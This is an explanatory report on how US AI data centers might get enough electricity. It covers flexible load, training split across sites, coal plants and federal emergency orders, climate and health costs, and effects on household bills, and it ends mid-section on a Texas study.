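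Better software could lower the cost of cutting a data center's power use. *Job-Level Workload Allocation for Data Centers Under Flexible Interconnections* (2026) found in a one-year simulation that choosing individual jobs to slow down or pause reduced the cost of cuts by 12% compared with ranking jobs in broad priority groups. In September 2026, Emerald AI, Google, Nvidia and others formed an alliance to agree on common standards and seek faster grid connections for flexible data centers.

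### Spreading one training run across several sites

The largest US power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW, but training a leading model could require 10 GW by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Chips are becoming about 40% more efficient each year, but compute is growing faster. Companies have also reduced the power they need by training for longer, and many runs now last over 100 days. Epoch AI expects run times to grow more slowly because developers want to try new ideas quickly. They would then need more power at once.

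In October 2025, Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov described how a company could divide a 10 GW training run among a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers. Each site would need about 830 MW on average, less than the largest AI data center already uses. In the usual method, every site trains its own copy of the model on different data. After each step, the sites exchange their changes over fiber-optic cables, combine them and continue from the same updated model.

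Distance need not be a serious obstacle, as a rough calculation shows. If a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each change takes two bytes, a full set of changes is 2 terabytes. A connection of 10 terabits per second can send that in 1.6 seconds. If each training step takes 30 seconds, sending the changes adds about 5% to the training time, or less if the chips keep working while the data travels.

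This would let a company use small amounts of spare capacity in many places, though it would not produce any electricity. The company could put training sites in the regions where Johnson and colleagues found room for flexible users, and keep Virginia for services that need to be near customers. Sevilla and Troynikov expect companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first, probably because one site is simpler to run.

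### Building abroad or in orbit

A company can also look for power in another country. The United States had almost three-quarters of AI computing clusters in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), so there should be room for growth elsewhere. But foreign grids have queues too, and gas power is far more expensive in Europe and East Asia than in the United States. Power can be much cheaper in countries with plenty of hydropower. Companies also have to consider US controls on chip exports, the security of their models and, in the Gulf, the risk of attack.

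SpaceX and several other companies want to put data centers in orbit, where solar panels can be in sunlight almost all the time. These data centers wouldn't have to wait for a utility or a county permit, but launches are expensive. Suppose a satellite weighs 10 kg for each kilowatt it supplies to its chips, which would be a light design. Satellites supplying a gigawatt would then weigh 10,000 tonnes. At $1,500 per kilogram, launching them would cost $15 billion, or about 45 cents per kilowatt-hour if they lasted five years and the company paid 10% interest. At $200 per kilogram, the launch cost would fall to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Neither figure includes the cost of the satellites, which also need large radiators to get rid of the chips' heat. Orbital data centers are unlikely to provide a significant share of AI's power by 2030.

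### Adding up the gigawatts

In December 2025, researchers at Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Ostrovsky's 2026 guide similarly argues that AI companies can afford gas turbines or solar power, may be able to use less power at peak times, and can link several sites if one cannot get enough power. Ostrovsky concedes that reducing use at peak times must be difficult, or data centers would already be doing it.

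The cost estimates above support the claim that companies can afford these options, but whether there will be enough power depends partly on demand. Johnson and colleagues use EPRI's medium projection, in which US data centers add 49 GW to peak demand between 2024 and 2030. If AI's recent growth continues instead, American AI data centers alone could need 100 GW by 2030. They probably had about 22 GW at the end of 2025, or three-quarters of the world total, so they would need another 78 GW.

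The credit-rating company Moody's estimates that the United States will need 45 GW of new power plants for data centers through 2030, at a cost of US$110 billion (S$140 billion), according to the Straits Times article *America's AI boom needs $140b in new power plants, new estimate shows* (2026). About 30% of that capacity, or 13.5 GW, would be at the data centers themselves. Over 30 GW of the total would be gas, and most of the rest would be solar and storage, with less than 5% from nuclear restarts.

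Moody's started from the IEA's forecast that US data centers will use 426 TWh in 2030 and calculated what they would require, not how much the industry could build. The 45 GW is rated capacity. These plants would contribute around 30 GW when demand peaks, based on PJM's ratings for gas and nuclear and an allowance of about 4 GW for solar and batteries.

The table combines new plants with the spare capacity that flexible data centers could use on the existing grid. In the cautious case, half of the new plants arrive late and the grid can take only 10 GW of flexible data centers, the amount that required no cuts in Johnson and colleagues' model. The middle case includes 25 GW of flexible data centers, which would face cuts in at most three hours a year in the same model. The optimistic case uses the full 45 GW and the Duke estimate.

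| GW by 2030 | Cautious | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| New plants | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Room on the existing grid | 10 | 25 | 76 |
| Total | 25 | 55 | 121 |
| Compared with 49 GW of new demand | 24 short | 6 spare | 72 spare |
| Compared with 78 GW of new demand | 53 short | 23 short | 43 spare |

Flexible load accounts for 66 GW of the 96 GW difference between the lowest and highest totals. Without it, the new plants in the middle case would fall 19 GW short of even the smaller demand. The result also depends on other new plants making up for retirements and for growth in everyone else's demand. Otherwise, the 50 to 75 GW of retirements that McKinsey forecasts by 2030 could use up most or all of the room on the existing grid. Developers could exceed Moody's figures if they found the land to build more solar power and batteries of their own.

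Getting power looks harder over the next two years than in 2030. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecasts that the United States will add less than 10 GW of gas capacity a year in 2026 and 2027, with more from 2028. In 2025, Anthropic expected the American AI industry to need at least 50 GW by 2028, about 28 GW more than the industry had at the end of 2025. A developer whose chips arrive in 2027 without a grid connection will probably have to rely on rented turbines, engines, batteries or an agreement to use less power at peak times.

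## Could coal fill the gap, and what would it cost?

Coal is the most likely fallback if other power falls short, because the plants already exist, are connected to the grid and sit idle much of the time. The United States has 168 GW of coal plants, according to the National Coal Council's 2026 presentation *Maximizing the Value of the U.S. Coal Fleet*. The council advises the energy secretary, and its chair and vice-chair are coal executives. Running nonstop, these plants could generate about 1,470 TWh a year. Iraola reports that they generated 731 TWh in 2025, about half that amount.

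The coal fleet was much larger in 1999, when Huber and Mills called for more coal. Since 2010, owners have closed 154 GW of coal plants or converted them to gas.

### Running plants harder, keeping them open and building more

Power companies could run existing coal plants for more hours, keep them open past their planned closing dates, or build new ones. These options would help at different times and by very different amounts.

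American coal plants ran at about 70% of capacity in the late 2000s. If they returned to that level, they would produce about 300 TWh a year more than in 2025, or 34 GW on average. In *Coal's comeback*, McClallen (2026) quotes Jim Grech, who runs the mining company Peabody Energy and chairs the National Coal Council, as saying that running the plants at historic levels could cover several years of growth in demand. This is roughly right, since US generation grew by 119 TWh in 2025. Mines would have to dig about 165 million more short tons of coal a year (a short ton is 2,000 pounds), which would put their output almost a third above what the EIA expects for 2026.

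Much of the extra electricity would come outside peak hours, however, because almost every coal plant in working order already runs when demand peaks. Running the plants more in April or at three in the morning would not help PJM meet demand on a hot July evening. The extra off-peak electricity would be useful if data centers agreed to cut back at peak times, because they would need a lot of energy in all the other hours, or if gas became scarce or expensive.

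Delaying coal plant retirements helps meet peak demand. Owners plan to close 13 GW of coal plants by the end of 2027, according to the EIA, and the National Coal Council counts 60 GW of planned closures by 2035. At PJM's rating for coal, 84% of capacity, keeping all 13 GW would preserve about 11 GW at peak demand. That is more than new gas plants are likely to add in either 2026 or 2027. But because these coal plants already supply the grid, keeping them only prevents a loss, and supply for new data centers will grow only if new plants open as well.

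Owners are already keeping coal plants open longer. Iraola found that they planned to close 8.5 GW of coal plants in 2025 but closed only 2.6 GW, the least since 2010. They delayed closing 4.8 GW and canceled the closure of another 1.1 GW. The Energy Department says that more than 17 GW of coal power was "saved" that year, over twice the EIA's tally, perhaps because the department also counts plants with much later closing dates.

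New American coal plants will add almost no capacity by 2030. The last large one to open was the 932 MW Sandy Creek plant in Texas in 2013, and power companies are not building any others, according to *Coal Is Rising Along with Solar in the U.S. Power System*, an Inside Climate News article reposted on e-mc2.gr. The National Coal Council wants the government to offer grants and loan guarantees for new plants, which suggests that private investors do not find them attractive.

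China had about 1,200 GW of coal plants at the end of 2024, seven times as much as the United States, and they ran at a little over half of capacity. Running them at 70% would produce about 1,800 TWh more a year. The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* projected that Chinese data centers would use only about 175 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024. Some of the idle capacity backs up wind and solar, so China could not use all of it around the clock, but a tenth of the extra 1,800 TWh would be enough for the growth of its data centers. Chinese companies also started building 94.5 GW of coal plants in 2024, according to the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air and Global Energy Monitor, two groups that track coal power.

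| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Run existing plants at 70% of capacity | 34 GW on average, but little at peak times | about 200 GW on average |
| Delay retirements | 13 GW through 2027, 60 GW through 2035 | little, because few plants are closing |
| Build new plants | almost nothing by 2030 | tens of gigawatts a year |

### Did data centers cause coal's recovery?

US coal generation rose 13% in 2025, and many people blamed data centers. The main source of evidence, the EIA's *U.S. Energy-Related Carbon Dioxide Emissions, 2025* (2026), attributes the growth in electricity generation to a hot summer and to demand from data centers and factories. It reports that carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions from power plants rose by 4%, or 58 million tonnes, after a long decline. Later news coverage, such as Bittle's *Data centers are slowing America’s shift away from coal* (2026) in the climate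 magazine Grist, put more emphasis on the data centers.

The EIA's figures show how generation from each source changed:

| Source | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Coal | +85 TWh |
| Solar | +75 TWh |
| Wind | +12 TWh |
| Gas | −64 TWh |
| All electricity | +119 TWh |

Solar and wind together supplied 87 TWh of the growth. If gas plants had produced as much as in 2024, coal generation would have risen by only about 21 TWh. Three-quarters of coal's increase therefore replaced gas rather than meeting new demand.

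Generators switched to coal because gas prices rose. Gas cost 58% more in 2025 than in 2024, according to Canary Media, because of cold weather and LNG exports. Fuel for an efficient gas plant cost 2.4 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025, compared with about 1.5 cents at 2024 prices. Fuel for a coal plant that pays $2.50 per MMBtu and turns a third of the heat into electricity costs about 2.6 cents. When the two fuels cost nearly the same, small differences in location and plant efficiency decide which plant runs, so many coal plants became cheaper to run than gas plants.

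Data centers still added to total demand. Their consumption grew by 29 TWh in 2024 and has probably grown faster since. The same increase in 2025 would have caused about a quarter of that year's growth in generation. The effect was larger in some places. Bittle reports that Virginia's utilities almost doubled their coal generation, though from a low base, and that Pennsylvania and West Virginia also burned more coal.

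The following year was a good test of which cause mattered more. Data centers kept growing in 2026, and the EIA expects total US generation to rise another 2.7% to a record. Yet power companies burned less coal than a year earlier in eight of the first ten months. The EIA forecasts a 7% fall in coal use for the year, which implies about 680 TWh of coal power, close to the 682.7 TWh that Argus Media reported it had forecast in March. The agency attributes the decline to new wind and solar plants and a 9% fall in the price power companies paid for gas in the spring and summer. It expects coal's share of US generation to fall from 17% in 2025 to 15% in 2027.

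Data center demand alone therefore does not seem enough to bring coal back. When Iraola modeled electricity demand growing faster than expected, most of the extra power came from gas plants running more. Steve Piper, an analyst at S&P Global, expects data centers to slow coal's long decline without ending it. A jump in the price of American gas would quickly increase coal use, since the coal plants are ready to run.

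### The emergency orders

The Trump administration has tried to keep coal plants open whether or not their owners want to run them. It relies on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary order a plant to operate for up to 90 days at a time during an emergency. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration used this power a total of 12 times, always at the request of a utility or grid operator, according to e-mc2.gr's *Unpacking Trump’s Use of Emergency Powers to Prop Up Coal*. Those orders usually let a plant briefly exceed its pollution limits. The new orders began in May 2025, and the plants' owners had not asked for them.

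The first was the 1,331 MW J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan, which its owner, Consumers Energy, had planned to close at the end of that month. By June 5, 2026, the department had issued 22 orders covering eight plants, a few of which burn other fuels (Feaster, 2026, *Cost of coal plant emergency orders already more than $300 million*). The five coal plants covered at the end of 2025 had a combined capacity of 3.2 GW, according to CleanTechnica's *U.S. Coal-Fired Generating Capacity Retired in 2025 Was the Least* (2026). The owners of three other plants, totaling 2.2 GW, postponed closing them without being ordered to.

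Feaster, of IEEFA, estimates that the orders had cost electricity customers at least $300 million by mid-May and were adding more than $30 million a month. Most of that cost comes from the Campbell plant. Walton (2026) reports in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* that Consumers Energy had spent more than $300 million on that plant alone by November. Federal regulators have let the company spread the cost across customers in much of the Midwest. If the department extends the orders to every large fossil-fuel plant due to close by the end of 2028, the cost would exceed $3 billion, according to an analysis commissioned by the environmental group Earthjustice and reported by Utility Dive.

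These sums are small for an AI company, though large for households. Campbell costs more than $640,000 a day to keep open, according to an environmental campaigner quoted by News From The States. That is about $176,000 a year for each megawatt, less than 2% of what an AI cloud company earns from a megawatt. Electricity from the Centralia plant in Washington State would cost up to $113 per megawatt-hour, according to its owner, while the average wholesale price in the region was under $28 in early 2026. An AI company earns about $1,250 from each megawatt-hour, so Centralia's power would still be worth buying if no other were available.

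Google, Microsoft and Amazon have another reason to avoid such a contract, because they have all promised to reduce their emissions. But they can benefit from coal without signing one, since a utility that keeps an old plant open may be able to connect more data centers.

The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-22* says Campbell is necessary because of "tight reserve margins" in the Midwest. Coal companies point to a heatwave in June 2025, when the plant supplied over 1 GW. It ran at 66% of capacity that month, according to the National Mining Association's *J.H. Campbell Plant Shows Why Every Megawatt Matters* (2025). The plant also ran every day during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026. The department's announcement, *Energy Secretary Saves Midwest from Losing Critical Coal Generation*, says that keeping coal plants open has probably saved hundreds of lives.

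None of this shows that the Midwest would have run short of power without Campbell. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, argues that the region's grid operator had studied the closure and found that it would not harm reliability, and that Consumers Energy had replaced the plant with more capacity at lower cost. Earthjustice, which is suing over the orders, says that even in the hour of highest demand in summer 2025, the grid had more than ten times Campbell's output to spare. Both oppose the orders, but the plant's owner also wanted to close it. The argument for keeping Campbell as insurance against growing demand is stronger than the argument that it prevented a blackout.

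A federal appeals court ruled 3–0 in September that the department had exceeded its authority (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*). The judges wrote that the department's definition of an emergency "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute" (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). The department still issued a seventh order for Campbell in November. In December the court rejected the department's attempt to overturn the ruling (Howland, 2026, *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*). The department may therefore have to rely on owners who want to keep their plants open, and rising demand gives more owners a reason to do so.

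### Breakdowns and repairs

Old coal plants may be unable to run even when ordered to stay open. F.B. Culley Unit 2 in Indiana, which began operating in 1966, was fully available on only five of the first 48 days of its order, and the grid operator did not need it on any of those five. Its owner told the department that preventing "an increasing risk of catastrophic mechanical failure" would cost $16.5 to $20.5 million and require at least four weeks of downtime. A unit at the Schahfer plant, also in Indiana, had stopped running five months before the department ordered it to stay open and had still not run by the end of March 2026. Craig Unit 1 in Colorado had not run since its order either.

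Even Campbell is often partly out of service. From July to September 2025, its three units produced no power on 27%, 80% and 32% of days, respectively, according to Earthjustice. Low demand may explain some of those days, but Earthjustice also lists broken parts and other failures. Bittle found that the plant generated less electricity in each of three recent quarters than in the same quarter a year earlier. The plants under emergency orders together burned less than 1% of the coal that US power plants used between June 2025 and March 2026, and Campbell burned 93% of that.

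Owners normally stop major maintenance a few years before a plant closes, because expensive new parts would not pay for themselves in the time left. If the closure is cancelled at short notice, the plant is in its worst condition, so plants under emergency orders are probably less reliable than the rest of the fleet. An owner who decides several years ahead to keep a plant open can spread the repairs out and do them properly.

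The rest of the fleet ran more in 2025 without widespread trouble. It averaged 49% of capacity between January and July, up from just under 42% a year earlier, according to Argus Media. Sustaining 70% would be harder for plants that are often more than 40 years old.

Repairs can still cost much less than new equipment. Culley's repairs cost about $180 to $230 per kilowatt of capacity, roughly an eighth of the price of a small gas turbine, which can also take years to arrive. The repaired plant might last only a few more years, but a data center waiting for a grid connection may not need it for longer. The United States Energy Association (2026) is more cautious but similarly argues that upgrades can extend the lives of some coal plants at a reasonable cost where there is no dependable alternative.

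### Does coal escape price shocks?

A gas crisis also raises the price of coal, because power companies that can't afford gas buy coal instead. After Russia cut off gas to Europe in 2022, the price of coal exported from Newcastle in Australia, the main benchmark in Asia, rose above $400 a tonne, from an average of about $140 in 2021. A plant that turns 38% of the heat into electricity gets about 2.65 megawatt-hours from a tonne of this coal, so its fuel cost rose from about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity to 15. Even then, coal was much cheaper than European gas, which peaked in August at the equivalent of 68 cents.

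American power companies fared much better. They buy most of their coal under long contracts, and much of it comes from Wyoming mines far from any export terminal. On average they paid only about a fifth more for coal in 2022 than in 2021, which added around half a cent per kilowatt-hour to the cost of generating power from coal.

In 2026 some Asian power companies switched to coal when the Gulf's LNG stopped arriving. The EIA reports that world prices for power-plant coal rose in the first half of the year because of stronger demand in Asia and Europe, and it expects US coal exports to grow by 11%. Coal prices probably rose much less than in 2022 because little gas needed replacing. According to the IEA, other producers made up for all but 8 billion cubic meters of the LNG lost from the Gulf between March and June. If power companies had replaced all the missing gas with coal, they would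 have needed around 17 million tonnes, or about 5% of the power-plant coal that ships carry in four months. They needed less than that because factories also cut their gas use.

The 2026 war also raised the price of oil, which mines and railroads depend on. Diesel averaged $6.29 a gallon at US filling stations in September, according to the EIA. A freight train carries a ton nearly 500 miles on a gallon, so at that diesel price, moving coal 1,000 miles would take about $13 of fuel per ton, or 0.7 cents per kilowatt-hour generated. An oil shock therefore raises the cost of coal power slightly.

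Coal plants can soften a gas price shock in the United States, as the National Mining Association argues. Without them, power companies would have to keep buying gas at any price. This protection works best while American coal is hard to export. Bittle notes that the Trump administration wants to help build a terminal for shipping coal to Asia, which would raise mining companies' sales but also expose American power plants more to Asian prices.

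When gas plants set the wholesale price, the owners of coal plants sell their power at that price and keep the difference, so a data center buying at the wholesale price doesn't benefit from coal's lower cost. To pay a price based on the cost of coal power, a data center needs either a long-term contract with the plant or a utility whose regulator ties prices to costs. The National Coal Council recommends both long-term contracts with large users and building data centers next to coal plants.

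### The climate cost of 10 GW

If coal plants supplied 10 GW of data centers day and night, they would need to deliver 87.6 TWh a year (10 GW × 8,760 hours). Coal generation rose by almost as much in 2025, 85 TWh, so the US fleet could produce this amount.

US coal plants emitted 750 million tonnes of CO2 in 2025, according to the EIA's *What are U.S. energy-related carbon dioxide emissions by source and sector?*. Dividing by 731 TWh gives about 1 tonne per megawatt-hour. An efficient gas plant emits about 0.4 tonnes. So:

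*coal: 87.6 million MWh × 1 tonne = about 88 million tonnes a year*

*gas: 87.6 million MWh × 0.4 tonnes = about 35 million tonnes a year*

The figure for coal equals 1.8% of all US energy-related emissions in 2025. The calculation leaves out methane, a strong greenhouse gas that escapes from coal mines, gas wells and pipelines. If 2% of the gas leaked before reaching the plant, the gas plant's warming effect over a century would rise by about a fifth, but gas would keep a large advantage over coal.

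To compare this damage with the price of electricity, economists put a dollar value on the harm from each tonne of CO2. At $200 a tonne, the value used in a study covered in the next section, coal's climate cost is $17.5 billion a year, or 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is almost four times the 5.2 cents that the EIA expects US wholesale electricity to average in 2026. The gas plants' climate cost is $7 billion a year, or 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. These are external costs, meaning that the buyer of the electricity doesn't pay them.

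Economists' estimates of the damage from a tonne of CO2 vary widely, mostly because they disagree about how much weight to give harm in the distant future. The Biden administration used about $51 until 2023, when its Environmental Protection Agency moved to about $190. Even at $51, coal's climate cost would be 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly as much as the electricity itself costs.

A charge of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour would not make AI computing unprofitable. For an H100, it would add about $2,400 a year, or 16% of the rent. But it would give the company good reason to use a power source other than coal. Efficient gas would reduce the charge by 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, and solar panels with batteries would avoid almost all of it.

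If 10 GW of new data centers simply connected to the grid, emissions would rise by less than 88 million tonnes, because gas plants would probably supply most of the extra power. The 88-million-tonne coal figure applies if gas is too scarce or expensive to use, or if coal plants that would otherwise close stay open and run around the clock to power the data centers.

### Deaths, illness, ash and water

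Burning coal releases soot and sulfur dioxide, a gas that turns into fine particles in the air. People who breathe these particles for years are more likely to die of heart and lung disease. On-site gas turbines also pollute the local air, but they emit very little sulfur.

In *Mortality Risk from United States Coal Electricity Generation* (2023), Henneman, Choirat and colleagues attributed 460,000 deaths between 1999 and 2020 to 480 American coal plants. They modeled how the wind carried the plants' sulfur pollution, then compared people's exposure with death records from Medicare, the public health insurance program for Americans aged 65 and over. These deaths averaged 43,000 a year up to 2007 but had fallen to 1,600 a year by 2020.

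Coal generation fell by only about 60% over that time, so the remaining plants had become much cleaner. Deaths per TWh dropped from roughly 22 to 2, mainly because owners installed scrubbers, which remove sulfur from the exhaust, or closed plants that had none. At the 2020 rate, 87.6 TWh of coal power would kill about 180 older Americans a year.

An older study, *Electricity Generation and Health* (Markandya and Wilkinson, The Lancet, 2007), gives much higher numbers. It estimated that coal power in Europe caused 24.5 deaths and 225 serious illnesses per TWh, including hospital admissions and chronic bronchitis. For gas, it estimated 2.8 deaths and 30 serious illnesses per TWh. At its coal rates, 10 GW of coal power would cause about 2,100 deaths and 20,000 serious illnesses a year. The true number of deaths could be anywhere from a quarter of the estimate to four times the estimate.

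The lower estimate is probably closer for a modern American plant with scrubbers, but it leaves out deaths of people under 65 and pollutants other than sulfur. The higher estimate is close to the American rate before 2008, so it may be a fair guide to a plant with poor controls. Deaths could therefore be well above 180 if the extra power came from the oldest plants. The National Coal Council also wants changes to federal pollution rules, which it blames for many closures, and looser limits on sulfur or soot would increase deaths.

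US agencies have usually valued preventing one death at around $13 million when judging new rules. At that value, the deaths would add about 3 cents to the external cost of each kilowatt-hour under the lower estimate, or 32 cents under the higher one. Even 3 cents is more than half the wholesale price.

Burning coal also leaves ash, which contains arsenic, lead and mercury. Generating 87.6 TWh takes about 49 million short tons of coal at the fleet's average rate of coal use in 2025. If a tenth of that is ash, the plants would produce almost 5 million tons a year. Manufacturers put much of America's ash into concrete and wallboard, and power companies bury the rest in landfills or store it wet in ponds. In 2008 a dike failed at the Kingston plant in Tennessee and released about 5.4 million cubic yards of wet ash onto nearby land and rivers. The cleanup cost over $1 billion.

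Most power plants need water for cooling. Macknick and colleagues (2012) reviewed published measurements for the National Renewable Energy Laboratory and found that a typical coal plant with cooling towers evaporates about 690 gallons per megawatt-hour, compared with about 200 for an efficient gas plant. Generating 10 GW from coal would take about 60 billion gallons a year, as much as 550,000 American families use at home. This may be hard to supply in dry regions, and some plants have to reduce output when rivers run low or become too warm, often during hot weather that raises electricity demand.

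The table gives the yearly totals for 10 GW.

| | Coal | Efficient gas |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 | 88 million tonnes | 35 million tonnes |
| Climate cost at $200 a tonne | $17.5 billion | $7 billion |
| Deaths at the US rate for 2020 (age 65 and over) | 180 | – |
| Deaths at the European rate | 2,100 | 250 |
| Serious illnesses at the European rate | 20,000 | 2,600 |
| Ash | 5 million short tons | none |
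| Water evaporated | 60 billion gallons | 18 billion gallons |

### Is there a cheaper substitute?

The coal industry mainly argues that coal plants can run when other sources can't. They keep weeks of fuel on site, while gas plants depend on pipelines and gas wells that can freeze. According to McClallen, the National Coal Council says that on the day Winter Storm Fern peaked, coal increased its output more than any other source and saved customers over $1 billion. The estimate comes from an interested party, but its logic is sound, because gas prices jump in severe cold, which makes plants that burn other fuels valuable.

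The council also argues that keeping coal is cheaper than replacing it. Its presentation puts the cost of running the plants now due to retire at $6 billion a year. Replacing them would cost $9 billion with wind and batteries, $12 billion with solar and batteries, and $60 billion with solar alone. Solar alone is not a realistic replacement for a coal plant, and its figure is probably so high because panels contribute so little at peak times. The comparison also leaves out gas plants on their own, which have been a common replacement for coal.

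Its largest omission is the external cost. If the coal plants cost 3 cents per kilowatt-hour to run, $6 billion would pay for 200 TWh, and generating it would emit about 200 million tonnes of CO2. At $200 a tonne, those emissions would cause $40 billion of damage a year, while using coal instead of wind and batteries would save $3 billion. Even at $51 a tonne, the damage would be over $10 billion.

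Energy Innovation, a think tank that supports clean energy, finds that clean power is cheaper even without counting the damage. It compared two ways of meeting the growth in US demand through 2030. Relying heavily on fossil fuels would add $29.7 billion a year to customers' bills by 2030, and using more solar, wind and batteries would make that increase $5.1 billion smaller. If coal and gas prices jumped as they did in 2022, costs would rise by $40.5 billion a year in the fossil-fuel case, and the increase would be $8.4 billion smaller in the clean one. This finding does not directly contradict the National Coal Council, because the fossil-fuel case includes expensive new gas plants as well as old coal plants. An existing coal plant could be cheaper to run than any new plant if it is in good condition, but might not be if it needs $20 million of repairs for 90 MW.

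Builders are already adding enough wind and solar power to replace the coal plants that will close soon. The EIA expects 72 GW of new solar and 20 GW of new wind in 2026 and 2027. At PJM's ratings, these would supply about 16 GW at peak demand, not counting batteries, while the 13 GW of coal plants due to retire would supply 11 GW. But the ratings are averages, and solar panels produce nothing on a winter night, when coal is most useful. New data centers would also need much more than the 5 GW difference.

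A grid could get most of coal's reliability with little of the damage by keeping old plants in reserve. If 10 GW of coal plants ran for only 200 hours a year, they would generate 2 TWh and emit about 2 million tonnes of CO2, compared with 88 million if they ran at full power all year. Centralia, which has 670 MW and apparently did not run between December and June, costs about $6.2 million a month to keep available. At that rate, 10 GW would cost $1.1 billion a year, about 1% of what AI companies could earn from 10 GW of data centers. The owners would also have to keep the plants in good repair and start them many hours before a peak in demand, because a cold coal plant cannot reach full power quickly.

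## Who else pays, and could opposition slow construction?

Customers in much of the Midwest are paying to keep the Campbell coal plant open, whether or not they live near a data center. New data centers can also raise or lower other people's bills more directly. Voters who blame data centers for their bills may stop companies from building them in places that have enough power.

### How one customer's demand changes another's bill

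When demand rises, grid operators turn to plants with higher fuel costs, which raises the wholesale price for everyone. In some regions customers also pay a capacity price, which rewards power plants for being available and goes up as spare capacity runs out. On the other hand, power lines and substations cost about the same to own however much electricity flows through them. A large new customer that pays part of this fixed cost leaves less for everyone else. If all customers pay the same rate:

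*average price = wholesale price + fixed costs / total sales*

Suppose a utility sells 100 TWh a year, its grid costs $8 billion a year, and wholesale electricity, including capacity, costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Customers pay 13 cents. Data centers then add 10 TWh of annual demand, or a steady 1.1 GW. If the existing lines can carry it, the grid's share of the price falls from 8 cents to 7.3. Everyone then pays less unless the wholesale price rises by more than 0.7 cents, or about 15%. But if the utility has to spend another $800 million a year on new lines, the saving disappears and any rise in the wholesale price makes customers worse off.

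### Bills up to 2024

Until recently, growth in demand seems to have helped other customers. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Berkeley Lab found in 2025 that states where electricity use grew tended to have smaller price increases than average. This is only a correlation, and low prices may have attracted the new demand.

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), two of them at EPRI, tried to separate cause from effect in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* by using the US government's 1947 plan for the interstate highway system. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow the highways, and data centers need fiber. States with more miles of planned highway therefore attracted more data centers for a reason unrelated to today's electricity prices, at least after allowing for each state's population and GDP.

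The paper estimates that every 10% increase in a state's data center capacity between 2015 and 2024 lowered average residential electricity prices by about 0.4%. At that rate, the growth from 2019 to 2024 would have cut the typical customer's prices by 6%, but using only data from those years halves the estimate to about 3%. Simpler comparisons within states show almost no effect. The method also assumes that highways affect electricity costs only through data centers, so it fails if they also matter in other ways, such as by changing where factories are. The safest conclusion is that data centers did not raise average household prices in this period. In Virginia, where data centers used over 20% of the electricity, prices rose about as much as in the average state. Prices rose most in California, where data centers grew slowly and utilities spent heavily on preventing wildfires.

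Watten and colleagues warn that the effect could reverse if new supply is scarce. Growth lowers the average price only if the extra electricity, including any new plants and lines, costs less than the existing average. Gas turbines and transformers now cost much more than they did for most of those ten years. Utilities might also build for data centers that never open, and other customers would then pay for the unused equipment.

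### A forecast for the whole country

The most complete estimate for the next decade comes from the economists Darmouni, Lehner and Zhang, in *The Energy Cost of AI and Data Centers* (2026). They collected plans for 420 US data center developments, totaling about 113 GW by 2035, and ranked each region's power plants from cheapest to most expensive to run to build a supply curve. They added the data centers' demand to each curve to find which plant would set the new price, then used a model of the economy to estimate how much less other businesses would produce at that price.

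Data center plans are concentrated in a small share of US counties. Only 136 of more than 3,000 counties have a planned development, and 20 counties have 60% of the planned capacity, according to *AI Data Centers Amplify Grid and Energy Price Risks* (2026), a summary from HEC Paris, Darmouni's business school. Counties with planned developments have more than five times as much gas generation as other counties, but their wind and solar resources are not much better.

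The table shows the results for 2035 if nobody builds new power plants.

| | Per year |
|---|---|
| Data centers' electricity bill | $85 billion |
| Lost output in the rest of the economy | $20 billion (0.07% of 2023 GDP) |
| Extra profit for electricity generators | $60 billion |
| Extra profit for fuel suppliers | about $20 billion |
| Climate damage at $200 per tonne of CO2 | about $80 billion |

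The loss of output is small because many existing gas and coal plants could run more, and because electricity is only about 2% of the economy's production costs. But higher bills can hurt households without reducing output much. If a household pays $200 more for the same electricity and a power company keeps the money as profit, the household is worse off but GDP barely changes.

The climate damage corresponds to 400 million tonnes of CO2 a year, about 8% of US energy-related emissions in 2025. Efficient gas plants supplying 113 GW day and night would emit about as much.

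Texas, Virginia and the Carolinas would account for two-thirds of the lost output. Their wholesale electricity prices would rise by 20 to 40%, and they would lose about 0.3% of their GDP. Texas would lose twice as much output as Virginia and the Carolinas despite receiving about 40% less data center demand, because it would have to start running its expensive power plants sooner.

New power plants near the data centers would nearly eliminate the loss of output. They would cost about $300 billion if they ran on gas, or $800 billion if they were renewable with storage. Choosing renewables would barely change average prices, since an old gas or coal plant would often still set the price, but it would cut emissions and reduce the effect of a gas shock.

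That protection may be worth a lot. When Darmouni and colleagues raised gas costs by 20%, output outside the data center sector fell by roughly 0.15% of GDP. That is about twice the 0.07% in the table for the entire data center load, though HEC Paris describes the two effects as comparable. If the 0.15% includes the data centers' own effect, the two are roughly equal. Either way, a fairly ordinary rise in gas prices would do at least as much damage as a decade of data center construction, and the new data centers would make the country more vulnerable to such a rise.

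The model uses annual totals, so it excludes the few hours when grids run short, as well as batteries and blackouts. It could therefore miss the most expensive effect of using up a region's reserve margin. It also treats data center demand as fixed, assigns no value to what AI produces, and leaves out the rules that divide costs between households and businesses. It includes every planned development, although developers will probably cancel many.

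### What Texas households might pay

A more detailed study of Texas fills some of these gaps. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models the state's grid, including limits on its power lines, in three-hour steps from May to October. It adds 371 announced projects that would need 38.9 GW by 2030, then finds the cheapest combination of new plants, batteries and lines.

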